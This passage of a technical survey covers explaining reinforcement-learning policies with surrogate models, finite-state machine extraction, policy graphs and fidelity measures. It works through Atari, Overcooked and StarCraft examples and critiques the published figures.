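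Nine clusters form 36 pairs and 18 clusters form 153, so the entire surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man is based on 36 examples. In the worked example for the PPO agent, the logistic regression calculates scores for only four of the nine actions. The other five apparently never occur among the labels, and if so, this surrogate can never choose them. The linear regression predicts an action's number and rounds it down, so a prediction of 6.37 becomes action 6. This wrongly treats action 6 as halfway between actions 5 and 7, when the numbers only identify the actions.

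The features have no known meaning. For example, the tree for the PPO agent first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, but nobody knows what this corresponds to in the maze. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this limitation and suggest using vision-language models to obtain interpretable features.

### Compressing a network's memory

A decision tree that receives only the current image has no access to a recurrent network's memory. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts recurrent networks into Moore machines, which are finite-state machines where each state has one action.

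Their main tool is the quantised bottleneck, an autoencoder whose code units can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. The method has five steps.

1. Run the network and record its memory and the features it calculates from each observation.
2. Train one bottleneck to compress and rebuild the memory, and another to do the same for the observation features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that everything it retains from the past and everything it receives from the present passes through three-valued codes.
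4. If the score has fallen, train the combined network to reproduce the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again, treat each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct observation code as an input symbol, and record which state follows each combination.

The rounding in step 2 interferes with training, which adjusts a network by calculating how small changes in its weights affect the output. A small change usually leaves a rounded value the same, so Koul and colleagues round the values when running the network but ignore the rounding when calculating the adjustments.

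The bottlenecks for the Atari agents' memory had at least 64 units, enough for about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, but only 1 to 2,621 codes occurred in practice, depending on the game and bottleneck size. A minimisation algorithm then merges states that have the same action and lead to equivalent states after every observation, much like grouping bisimilar states. Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols that always have the same effect.

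### Tasks with a known machine

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In one family of tasks, the agent has to name which of four modes a system is in without observing the mode directly. In the Amnesia variant, the current observation is enough. In Blind, the observations are useless and the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the agent has to use the observations and count steps.

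With four combinations of bottleneck sizes for each variant, the method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was a Tracker machine that had 50 states when 10 were enough and was 98 percent accurate. The correct machines also show how the agent uses memory. The Blind machine has only one observation symbol, so its transitions can't depend on what it observes. In the Amnesia machine, each symbol leads to the same state regardless of the previous state.

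The other test used the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. One rule, for example, accepts any string that doesn't contain three zeros in a row. Koul and colleagues write that they recovered the known machine for every grammar except the sixth. But their table also has a failure on the fifth, where the smaller bottleneck produced 115 states and the larger one the correct four.

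The sixth grammar accepts strings in which the numbers of ones and zeros differ by a multiple of three. Three states are enough to track this difference modulo three, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12. The network misclassified 1 percent of test strings, so a perfectly faithful machine would also have differed from the three-state one.

These results are good evidence that the method can recover memory when the task has a small exact solution. But the networks had only 8 or 10 memory units and learned by imitating a known correct policy. Agents that learn from rewards may solve a task in less orderly ways.

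### The Atari machines

The Atari agents had 32 memory units and learned by trial and error. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
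| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Some of the machines reveal surprising strategies. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent ignores the image, playing a fixed opening and then repeating a loop of actions. Koul and colleagues say this is hard to notice from watching it play. Both policies are open-loop, meaning that their actions depend only on the time step. In Pong, by contrast, each observation symbol leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so they concluded that the policy needs no memory.

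The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations. After clearing the first wall in Breakout, the agent has to press fire to continue. The extracted machine never does, so the game runs out of time. The bottlenecks learn to reconstruct typical states accurately, and a moment that occurs once per game adds very little to the average error. VIPER's weights address this kind of problem in trees, but Koul and colleagues did not use such weights.

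### What minimisation merges

Koul and different co-workers later concluded that the minimised machines were a poor starting point for understanding a policy. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) shows four frames from Pong that all lead into the same state of a minimised machine, although they look like quite different moments of play. Minimisation preserves which action follows which recorded history, but it can merge different situations if the same action suits them.

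Gaps in the recordings probably make such mergers easier. A Pong machine with 380 states and 374 observation symbols has more than 142,000 possible state-symbol pairs, and the recorded games contain only a small fraction of them. Both papers cite a minimisation algorithm for incomplete tables. It can merge two states if no recorded transition distinguishes them, but those states might behave differently in situations that were not recorded.

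Results from Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft under conditions that vary between runs, support this suspicion. One machine with 1,389 states scored 204.9, while its minimised version, with 19 states, scored 147. Equivalent machines should score the same apart from chance. Minimisation did not lower scores in the deterministic Atari games, where each run repeats the recorded situations.

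Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace a fixed series of states with one arrow, unroll loops that the agent follows only once, and combine parallel arrows between two states. This leaves the decision points, which are states where the next step depends on the observation. A Bowling machine with 630 states has only five decision points.

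To find what matters at a decision point, they compare two observations that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between their codes. One Pong machine reached a certain decision point once per round. The two images were almost identical, and the important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. From the pixels alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent was planning its shot.

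Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such decisions were necessary. Functional pruning removes branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and redirects the machine to the most common branch. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the removal is permanent. They pruned two machines for each of seven Atari games. All 14 ended up with no decision points and no loss of score, including a Space Invaders machine that started with 102. Each of these games can therefore be played just as well with a fixed sequence of actions taken from the agent's machine.

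The unpruned machine shows that the original network's actions depended on the image, even though pruning shows that the game doesn't require it. Danesh and colleagues compare such a policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The driver would arrive just as well without checking the temperature.

Koul and colleagues found a Pong policy that needs observations but no memory, while Danesh and colleagues found one that needs no observations. The networks came from separate training runs, but both descriptions could fit the same agent. In a deterministic game, almost every moment in a repeated routine can have its own observation code, so a table indexed by observation would give the same actions as one indexed by time. Telling the two explanations apart would require a game that departs from the routine.

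The method gave clearer results on control tasks with random starting positions. The pruned CartPole machine kept two decision points and still achieved the maximum score. It pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until the velocity and angle together trigger another switch. On Lunar Lander, 184 of 195 decision points remained after pruning in one machine and 230 of 249 in the other. The observations clearly mattered, but Danesh and colleagues could not give a short description of the policy.

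Atari games with added randomness were harder still. Different episodes produced mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the compression may be inadequate, or that the networks may store many separate routines and use the closest match. INTERPRETER's small trees did well on randomised Atari games, which suggests that named object coordinates help a surrogate generalise, although the two studies used different networks.

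### Controllers with an exact score

More recent work uses extraction to make recurrent policies verifiable. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the agent has only partial information about the state, but the engineers have a complete model of the environment. Its system, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network with PPO and then extracts a finite-state controller whose action and next memory state can both depend on the observation and be random.

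One of Lexpop's two extraction methods is Alergia, an automata-learning algorithm. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree, where histories with the same beginning share a path. It then merges two points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between the agent's later choices from each point, given the same subsequent observations and actions. The number of memory states depends on the data.

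The other method trains a new network that must choose one of a fixed number of memory states at each step. Hudák and colleagues designed it to overcome problems they identify in Koul and colleagues' bottleneck, where the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units and memory updates cannot be random. In the new network, the user sets the maximum number of memory states.

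Combining a controller with the model of the environment gives a Markov chain. Each of its states is a pair consisting of an environment state s and a memory state n:

P(s',n'|s,n) = η(n'|n,z) Σₐ δ(a|n,z) P(s'|s,a)

Here z is the observation in s, δ gives the probability of each action, and η gives the probability of each next memory state. This is the sum that turns an MDP and a policy into a chain, with η added for the memory. A model checker can calculate the controller's expected reward directly from this chain. For the network, Hudák and colleagues could only estimate the reward from 512 simulations.

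The table gives averages over ten training runs, and higher values are better. The size of Alergia's controllers is in brackets. The neural method's controllers had three memory states in every task. SAYNT is an existing planner that searches for a controller using the model, without training a network.

| Task | Observations | Network | Alergia | Neural extraction | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
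| maze-10 | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 2,200 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 | 0.40 |

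The controllers lose little of the networks' performance, and in five of the seven tasks they beat the planner. In harder tests, a single controller had to work in a whole family of environments, and its score was its performance in the worst one. In one such task, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the restriction to a few discrete memory states, the same extraction network matched the original, so the limited memory caused the gap and the better policy needed more than a handful of states.

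### Size against performance

If a surrogate scores as well as the network, it can perform the same task under the tested conditions, but this is weaker evidence that the two choose the same actions. In Qian and Zhao's experiments, a logistic regression chose the same action as the PPO agent in 82.9 percent of Ms. Pac-Man states but scored poorly. A tree for a deep Q-network in Road Runner agreed with the network in only 54.7 percent of states but scored higher. Several of INTERPRETER's programs also scored higher than the networks they were extracted from, so they must choose different actions in some states.

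Smaller surrogates usually perform worse, and the last improvements can require a much larger surrogate. In VIPER's Pong experiment, raising the margin from 20 points to 21 required six times as many nodes. The smaller tree, with 127 nodes, may be the better choice for explaining the agent's general strategy, provided readers know that it sometimes loses a point. Kohler and colleagues argue that large trees of this kind are not really interpretable, because nobody can work through them by hand.

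The published sizes also measure different things. A controller with three memory states needs an action rule for every combination of memory state and observation, so for evade-n17, which has 158,000 observations, the full table has about 474,000 rows. The smallest Pong machine has three states and ten observation symbols, so its diagram fits on a page, but each symbol stands for a group of compressed images. Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what the symbols mean.

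## Measuring fidelity: policy graphs of agents in a cooking game

Some researchers measure how faithfully a surrogate reproduces a policy by comparing scores, and others count matching actions. Maree and Omlin compared plots of their investment agents by eye. A surrogate can do well on one measure and fail completely on another. For example, in one kitchen of a cooking game, one surrogate matched the agent's score, while another never earned a point even though its states predicted the agent's actions slightly better.

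### Action agreement and reward gap

Action agreement is the share of tested states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action:

agreement = E 1[π(s) = π̂(s)], averaged over test states s

Here π̂ is the surrogate, and the bracket equals 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. In the cleaning robot example, a surrogate that uses only the battery level and always takes the most common action for that level matches the robot in 80 + 50 + 36 = 166 of the 200 recorded steps, or 83 percent. A surrogate that always cleans would match in 67 percent, so using the battery level adds only 16 percentage points.

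If a policy chooses actions at random, even a perfect copy won't always choose the same ones. When the policy picks among three actions with equal probability, the copy matches it only a third of the time. Comparing the two sets of action probabilities, for example by total variation distance, is better for such policies.

Agreement also counts every mistake equally, regardless of its consequences. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) extracts surrogates from networks that control units in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In its own method, FIPE, the surrogate is trained to maximize a reward that includes a penalty for disagreeing with the network. In the hardest task, the surrogate controls eight marines against eight opponents.

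| Surrogate | Action agreement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, VIPER | 0.765 | 0.007 |
| Decision tree, DAgger | 0.767 | 0.228 |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 0.769 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 0.774 | 0.643 |
| Decision tree, FIPE | 0.791 | 0.240 |

The agreement scores are within three percentage points of one another, but the win rates range from almost 0% to almost 80%. The surrogate with the highest agreement lost three quarters of its games. Liu, Chen and Tan's formula averages agreement over the states that the original network visits, but a surrogate playing on its own has to act in the states that its own errors lead to.

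The reward gap captures those results. It is the difference in average total reward between the policy and the surrogate acting in its place:

ΔR = E[total reward of π] − E[total reward of π̂]

A positive gap means that the surrogate earns less reward than the original agent. Calculating the gap requires running the surrogate in an environment, which may be unavailable or unsafe. The gap also does not reflect differences in behaviour that leave the total reward unchanged.

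### Entropy

Action entropy measures how uncertain the agent's action is given the current abstract state. Next-state entropy measures how uncertain the next abstract state is given both the current abstract state and the action.

Hₐ(s) = −Σₐ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

H_w(s) = −Σₐ P(a|s) Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) log₂ P(s'|s,a)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A whole graph's score is the average over its abstract states, weighted by the share of time the agent spends in each. The two entropies add up to H, the total uncertainty about the next step.

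The cleaning robot always cleans in High, so its action entropy there is zero. It is 0.95 bits in Middle and 0.47 bits in Low. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.48 bits. Splitting Middle by whether the robot is on the dock removes all the uncertainty in that band, and the average falls to 0.09 bits.

Both numbers come from the graph alone, without further comparison with the policy, so they are quick to calculate, but a poor graph can score well. If the agent visited a state only once, the recordings contain one action for it, so its entropy is zero. A discretiser that gives every recorded situation its own abstract state therefore scores perfectly but predicts nothing about new situations. More generally, splitting a group can never raise the action entropy on the same recordings. Next-state entropy is also zero if a single group contains everything.

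All the action entropy comes from grouping states when the policy is deterministic, but a stochastic policy's own randomness also contributes entropy, which no discretiser based on the same information can remove.

### The likelihood of a recorded run

A policy graph also assigns a probability to a whole run, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms and averaging gives a score per step, the trajectory likelihood in its negative form, where lower is better:

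L = −(1/T) Σₜ log₂ P(aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

Researchers who predict traffic use the same idea. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals* (2021) trains its model to minimize the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities along the route a real vehicle took through a map of lanes.

Suppose the robot goes from High to Middle and from Middle to Low by cleaning, then from Low to Middle by charging. The recorded probabilities are 20/80, 20/80 and 20/40, which correspond to 2, 2 and 1 bits. The total is 5 bits, or 1.67 per step.

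On the recordings used to build the graph, L equals the total entropy H, which is 1.36 bits per step for the robot. L is more informative on held-out data, where it is usually higher than H. The difference indicates how much the graph has fitted chance patterns in the original recordings.

A single transition that never occurred in those recordings has a probability of zero and makes L infinite. The builder therefore has to give unseen transitions some small probability, and the score depends on the value chosen. L also can't rank graphs with different discretisers, because a finer graph has to predict more detail at every step. The average of −log₂ P(a|s) on held-out data avoids this ranking problem, since every graph has to predict the same actions.

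### Which states to test

Each of these scores is an average over states, so it depends on which states are included. Measuring agreement both in the states the policy visits and in those the surrogate reaches shows whether errors accumulate as Ross and Bagnell described. The states the surrogate reaches matter most if it is meant to replace the policy, but if it is meant to explain the policy, the policy's own states are closer to what the reader wants to understand.

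An average over ordinary runs also hides errors in rare situations, such as the Breakout machine's failure to press fire. Reporting rare but important states separately would reveal these errors, but this requires knowing which states they are. Qian and Zhao fitted their surrogates using boundary states, where the agent is about to switch actions. Testing only on such difficult states would be demanding, but it would be a poor measure of fidelity in ordinary play.

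The choice of discretiser can also bias the result. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) describes traffic situations with eleven features. It tests several discretisers and uses one that was optimised for the same measures it reports. This is a sensible way to choose a discretiser, but the best of several candidates scores well partly by luck, so a fair estimate needs recordings that were not used in the selection.

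### Policy graphs built from predicates

Policy graphs with readable states go back to *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017). Hayes and Shah wanted robots to answer questions from the people who work beside them, so they described each abstract state with a combination of predicates in words a co-worker would use. The method needs only recorded behaviour, and they applied it to controllers based on hand-written rules, tabular reinforcement learning, and deep reinforcement learning.

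A program can use such a graph to answer several kinds of question. To answer "When do you charge?", it collects the abstract states in which the robot usually charges and looks for a short combination of predicates that separates them from the rest. The answer might be "when the battery is low, or when I am on the dock and the battery is not yet high". For "What will you do when the battery is low?", the program starts from the condition and reports the robot's usual action. For "Why didn't you charge?", it finds similar states in which the robot does charge and reports the predicates that differ.

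The demonstration paper *Policy graphs in action* argues that one can validate such explanations by using the graph as a surrogate agent and checking that it resembles the original. The strength of that argument depends on how one measures the resemblance.

### Two cooks and four discretisers

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) compared several measures on Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

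The layout determines how much the cooks need each other. In the Simple layout, they share a cramped room with one pot. In Random 0, a counter separates them, so the cook on the left has to pass onions and dishes across to the cook on the right, who makes and serves the soup.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues studied a pair of agents that learned together by PPO, and a PPO agent that had learned to work with an imitation of a human player. They call the latter the human-collaborating agent. An agent that acts at random served as a baseline. They recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps for each graph and used four discretisers:

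- Discretiser 1 records what the agent is holding, the state of each pot, and the best next move towards each kind of object.
- Discretiser 2 adds what the partner is holding.
- Discretiser 3 adds the partner's compass direction to discretiser 1.
- Discretiser 4 includes everything.

In a kitchen with one pot, the published lists of values allow 155,520 combinations for discretiser 1 and about 6.2 million for discretiser 4, compared with at most 600,000 recorded steps. Most combinations can't occur, because the agent's location fixes all the "best next moves". When the agent enters an unfamiliar state, the graph can substitute the known state that differs from it in the fewest predicates.

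The discretiser uses a planning program that comes with the game to calculate the best next moves, so the route-finding is done before counting begins. A graph built on this discretiser can show which object the agent tends to approach, but not how the network finds a route to it.

In the table, entropies are in bits, and the last column is the surrogate's average score minus the original's.

| Agent, layout and original score | Discretiser | Action entropy | Next-state entropy | Score difference |
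|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Simple (387.87) | 1 | 1.68 | 0.44 | −19.39 |
| | 2 | 1.62 | 0.78 | −15.51 |
| | 3 | 1.50 | 0.98 | −7.76 |
| | 4 | 1.43 | 1.02 | −3.88 |
| Human-collaborating, Simple (251.26) | 1 | 1.46 | 0.52 | −60.96 |
| | 2 | 1.41 | 0.74 | −34.66 |
| | 3 | 1.38 | 0.72 | −25.26 |
| | 4 | 1.31 | 0.90 | −7.36 |
| PPO, Random 0 (395.01) | 1 | 1.03 | 0.50 | −19.75 |
| | 2 | 0.98 | 0.62 | −15.80 |
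| | 3 | 0.98 | 0.67 | −11.85 |
| | 4 | 0.93 | 0.75 | −19.75 |
| Human-collaborating, Random 0 (107.99) | 1 | 1.70 | 0.48 | −107.99 |
| | 2 | 1.57 | 0.68 | −107.99 |
| | 3 | 1.65 | 0.79 | +0.61 |
| | 4 | 1.49 | 0.91 | +8.61 |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the reward gap as the original's score minus the surrogate's, as above, but their published figures subtract the original's score from the surrogate's. The reported gap of −107.99 shows this, because the original pair averaged 107.99 and these surrogates earned nothing. Under the stated formula, the same value would mean that the surrogates had doubled the original score.

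For the PPO agent in Simple, information about the partner makes the agent's actions easier to predict, as one would hope, and cuts the loss in score from about the value of one soup per episode to a fifth of that. Next-state entropy more than doubles because the graph now also has to predict the partner's movements. The losses are less precise than they appear. All twelve published differences for this kind of agent equal a whole percentage of the original score, so they were probably calculated from rounded ratios. In that case, −3.88 represents a loss that rounds to 1 percent, which could be anywhere from about 2 to 6 points.

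The fall in action entropy from 1.68 to 1.43 bits was certain to have this direction, since discretiser 4 only splits the groups of discretiser 1. Its size is the informative part, and the random agent helps to judge it. No predicate can predict that agent's actions, yet its action entropy in Simple also fell slightly, from 2.57 to 2.54 bits. Chance patterns in the recordings may therefore explain a few hundredths of a bit, but probably not a quarter of a bit. (The study gives each of the random agent's actions a probability of 20 percent. The game has six actions, and the measured entropy fits one sixth each, which gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits.)

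In Random 0, lower entropy no longer reliably indicates a better surrogate. For the PPO agent, discretiser 4 has the lowest action entropy but loses as much reward as discretiser 1. For the human-collaborating agent, discretiser 2 has a lower action entropy than discretiser 3 (1.57 bits against 1.65), but its surrogate serves no soup and earns no reward, while discretiser 3's surrogate matches the original agent.

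Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do not explain the zeros, which are surprising because even the random agent averaged 7.61 points in this layout, although with a different partner. A surrogate might score zero by getting stuck in a loop if it always took its most common action, but the paper describes surrogates that draw their actions from the recorded probabilities.

### When the surrogate does better than the agent

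With discretiser 4, the surrogate of the human-collaborating agent scored 8.61 points more than the original in Random 0. A higher score would be welcome in a replacement, but it is a warning sign in an explanation, because a real difference in score means that the surrogate and the agent behave differently. The same applies to the INTERPRETER programs that outscored their networks. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also note that such a graph has captured something other than the agent.

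The difference of 8.61 is unlikely to be due to chance. The original's scores had a standard deviation of 46.45 over 500 episodes, so its average has a standard error of about 2 points. If the surrogate's scores vary as much and come from as many episodes, 8.61 is about three standard errors of the difference between the two averages. The difference of 0.61 for discretiser 3 could easily be noise.

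One recorded run suggests how a surrogate might gain an advantage. Towards the end, the agent stood next to the serving area holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. It alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning, and never served the soup. This situation was not in the graph. A surrogate that used the action from the most similar known state might well have served the soup and scored higher, which would have hidden the failure that an engineer would most want to see. Nobody has tested whether this explains the 8.61 points.

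In a team game, the score also depends on the partner, so a small reward gap is weak evidence of fidelity unless the agent contributed to the reward. In a third layout, Unident_s, each cook has everything it needs on its own side. The human-collaborating agent failed to learn the task there, and its partner did all the work. Replacing this agent with its surrogates still preserved 87 to 89 percent of the pair's score.

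### A traffic light

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an invented example to show why entropy can favour the wrong graph. An agent faces a traffic light that is red 50 percent of the time, yellow 45 percent and green 5 percent, whatever the agent does. It can go up, left, down or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red brings a penalty, and nothing else affects the reward. The agent follows an optimal policy. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks left, down or right with equal probability.

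Suppose one graph keeps green separate and merges red with yellow. In the merged state, the agent goes left with probability (0.45 + 0.5/3)/0.95 = 0.65, and down or right with probability 0.175 each, which gives an entropy of 1.29 bits. The agent's action in green is certain, so the average entropy is 0.95 × 1.29 = 1.22 bits.

A second graph keeps red separate and merges yellow with green. Red has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In the merged state, the agent goes left nine times out of ten and up once, which gives 0.47 bits. The average is 0.5 × 1.58 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 1.03 bits.

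The second graph has the lower entropy, but a surrogate built from it goes up at only one green light in ten and earns a tenth of the reward, while the first graph's surrogate earns all of it. Because green is so rare, the entropy depends more on how much the agent's actions vary on red and yellow, where they don't affect the reward, than on its decision at green.

The published values are 0.89 and 0.71. They use natural logarithms, although the paper's formula specifies bits. The 0.89 also omits the 95 percent weight of the merged state. The ranking is the same.

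Action agreement can mislead in the same way. If the agent and the surrogate both sample their actions, they match 51 percent of the time with the graph that preserves green and 58 percent with the other. If the surrogate takes its most common action, the order reverses, with figures of 67 and 62 percent. A report of action agreement should therefore state how the surrogate chooses its actions.

Another option is to average the entropies without weighting them by time, as Liu, McCalmon and colleagues did for CAPS. This gives 0.64 bits for the graph that preserves green and 1.03 for the other, so here it leads to the right choice. In a large graph, however, a state the agent visited once counts as much as one it visited 10,000 times, and a state visited once always has zero entropy.

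### Goals as a test of the graph

All of these measures leave out what the agent is trying to achieve, except where the reward expresses it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues ask the person who wants an explanation to propose goals, called desires. A desire consists of a set of abstract states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil the desire in those states. They tested three desires: serving soup, adding an onion to a pot that already contains one, and putting the first onion into an empty pot.

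The graph shows how often the agent is in a position to fulfil each desire and how often it then takes the action. These two frequencies were enough to identify the failed agent in Unident_s, which was never in a position to fulfil any of the three desires.

Most of the time, even a competent cook is on its way to something, so they extend the idea backwards. The intention I_d(s) is the probability that the agent, starting from s, will reach a suitable state and take the action there:

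I_d(s) = Σₚ P(p) P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum is over all paths p from s to a state in S_d that do not fulfill the desire on the way, and P(p) is the product of the probabilities of the path's steps. "Intention" here means a probability in the graph, not anything found inside the network.

The user then sets a commitment threshold C. The graph attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d is above C, and two numbers describe the result:

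coverage = Σ P(s), over states with I_d(s) > C

reliability = Σ P(s) I_d(s) / Σ P(s), over the same states

Coverage, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call interpretability, is the share of time for which the graph provides an explanation. Reliability is the average probability that the agent goes on to do what the explanation predicts. Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Adding desires can increase coverage.

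With a threshold of 0.5 and discretiser 1, the PPO agent that makes and serves the soup in Random 0 has an attributed intention 77 percent of the time (its coverage), with a reliability of 91 percent. In Simple, where the cooks divide the work, coverage is only about 15 percent for the agents that specialise in serving. The random agent also has high reliability, but its coverage is below 0.1 percent, so either number alone would be misleading.

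The 91 percent reliability score is an average of values above 0.5, so it had to be above 50 percent. It is also calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so if the graph's transition probabilities are wrong, the score is wrong too. A direct test would run the agent again, record each attributed intention and count how many the agent fulfilled, but nobody did this.

Another problem is that the formula has no time limit. Even with a full battery, the cleaning robot is certain to run low and charge eventually, so its exact intention to charge when the battery is low is 1 in every state. The same holds for any agent that keeps returning to its task. The published algorithm avoids this only because it drops any path whose contribution falls below a cut-off, usually 0.0001. If each step has four equally likely outcomes, paths of seven steps or more fall below the cut-off, even though together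 they may be certain to reach the goal. An intention is therefore a goal that the agent will probably reach soon, where "soon" depends on the cut-off and on how much the graph branches. A more detailed discretiser may score lower simply because it spreads the same future over more paths.

### Answering what, how and why

A policy graph with intentions attached can be used to answer questions about an agent's purpose. In one state in Simple, the human-collaborating agent holds a dish beside a pot of finished soup. When a user asks what the agent intends to do, the program returns serving soup, with a probability of 0.82. When the user asks how the agent will do it, the program lists the steps that raise that probability most: pick up the soup, move right, move down, and hand it over.

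To explain why the agent took an action, the program calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention:

Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) I_d(s') − I_d(s)

In the soup example, the expected rise is only 0.01 because, outside the states where the desire can be fulfilled, I_d(s) is defined as an average over whatever the agent does next. If the agent always takes the same action in s, that action's expected outcome equals the average, so the expected rise is zero. The more predictable an action is, the less useful this calculation is for identifying its purpose. For such cases, the program also checks the probability that the intention does not fall.

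Plotting the intentions over a run also shows where the explanation fails. In one run of the human-collaborating agent in Random 0, no intention rose above the threshold between about steps 200 and 280. Both pots contained finished soup and the agent needed a dish, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. This gap led the researchers to a breakdown in teamwork that an average score would have hidden.

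The intention measures did not, however, detect the largest failure in the study. For the human-collaborating agent in Random 0, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that coverage and reliability hardly differed among the four discretisers, and only running the resulting surrogates in the game showed that two of them never earned a point.

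## Finding which features matter by changing the discretisation

The four Overcooked discretisers produced surrogates of very different quality from the same agents. This suggests that changing the bins of one feature and measuring how much worse the surrogate becomes could show whether an agent's actions depend on that feature. Maree and Omlin did something like this with their investment agents. They varied the sizes and number of bins and report that portfolio maturity "holds the most salient information", while the market indicators have less influence. They don't say which bins they changed or what they measured afterwards, and they give no numbers, so judging the finding requires first working out how such a test would go.

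### Merging, splitting and shifting bins

To test a feature, the experimenter changes its bins and keeps the other features' bins fixed. After each change, the experimenter refits the surrogate and scores its predictions of the agent's actions on held-out data by the average of −log₂ P(a|s).

Merging all of a feature's bins into one removes the feature from the surrogate. The rise in action entropy is then a measure of the feature's salience:

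Δ = H(A|Z) − H(A|Z,F)

Here A is the action, F is the bin of the feature under test, and Z is the bins of all the other features. Δ is how much information, in bits, F gives about the action beyond what Z gives.

With exact probabilities, Δ can't be negative. Merging two abstract states averages their action probabilities, and the entropy of an average of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies. If the cleaning robot always cleans in one state and always charges in another, each state has zero entropy, but an equal mixture of them has one bit. Merging two states in which the robot behaves identically doesn't change the entropy.

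In the robot's 200 recorded steps, the action entropy is 0.48 bits with three battery bands. It rises to 0.60 with Middle and Low merged, 0.65 with High and Middle merged, and 0.91 with all three merged. Knowing the battery band therefore reduces the action entropy by 0.44 bits in these recordings.

Shifting a boundary can show where the policy switches. The robot cleaned in four of the 40 Low steps. Suppose all four were between 28 and 30 percent charge, and all the charging steps in Low were below 28. Lowering the boundary from 30 to 28 percent moves the four steps into Middle and reduces the action entropy from 0.48 to 0.39 bits, so the new boundary describes the robot better than the observer's round number did. Similarly, if splitting a bin improves the held-out score, the feature also affects the action within that bin.

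### More bins than the data can support

Probabilities estimated from real recordings become less accurate as the bins get finer. Suppose an agent cleans 90 percent of the time regardless of some feature. A surrogate that leaves the feature out and has plenty of data scores 0.47 bits per step on new recordings. If the builder instead splits the feature so finely that each bin contains one recorded step, the action entropy of the recordings falls to zero, and the feature appears to predict the actions perfectly. But if the builder adds one imaginary step per action to avoid zero probabilities, the score on new recordings worsens to 0.76 bits.

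The investment models are vulnerable to this error because their features have very different numbers of bins, with 28 for maturity, three for the market indicator RSI and two for another indicator, MACD. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin every month to choose between two assets, and its 336 months are spread evenly over the 168 possible states, with two months in each. The true action entropy is one bit in every state. But the two tosses in a state match half the time, and the recorded entropy of that state is then zero, so the average recorded entropy is 0.5 bits. Merging bins puts more months into each state and brings the estimate closer to the true value.

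| Feature removed | States left | Months per state | Expected recorded entropy | Apparent salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 2 | 0.50 | |
| Maturity (28 bins) | 6 | 56 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| RSI (3 bins) | 56 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| MACD (2 bins) | 84 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

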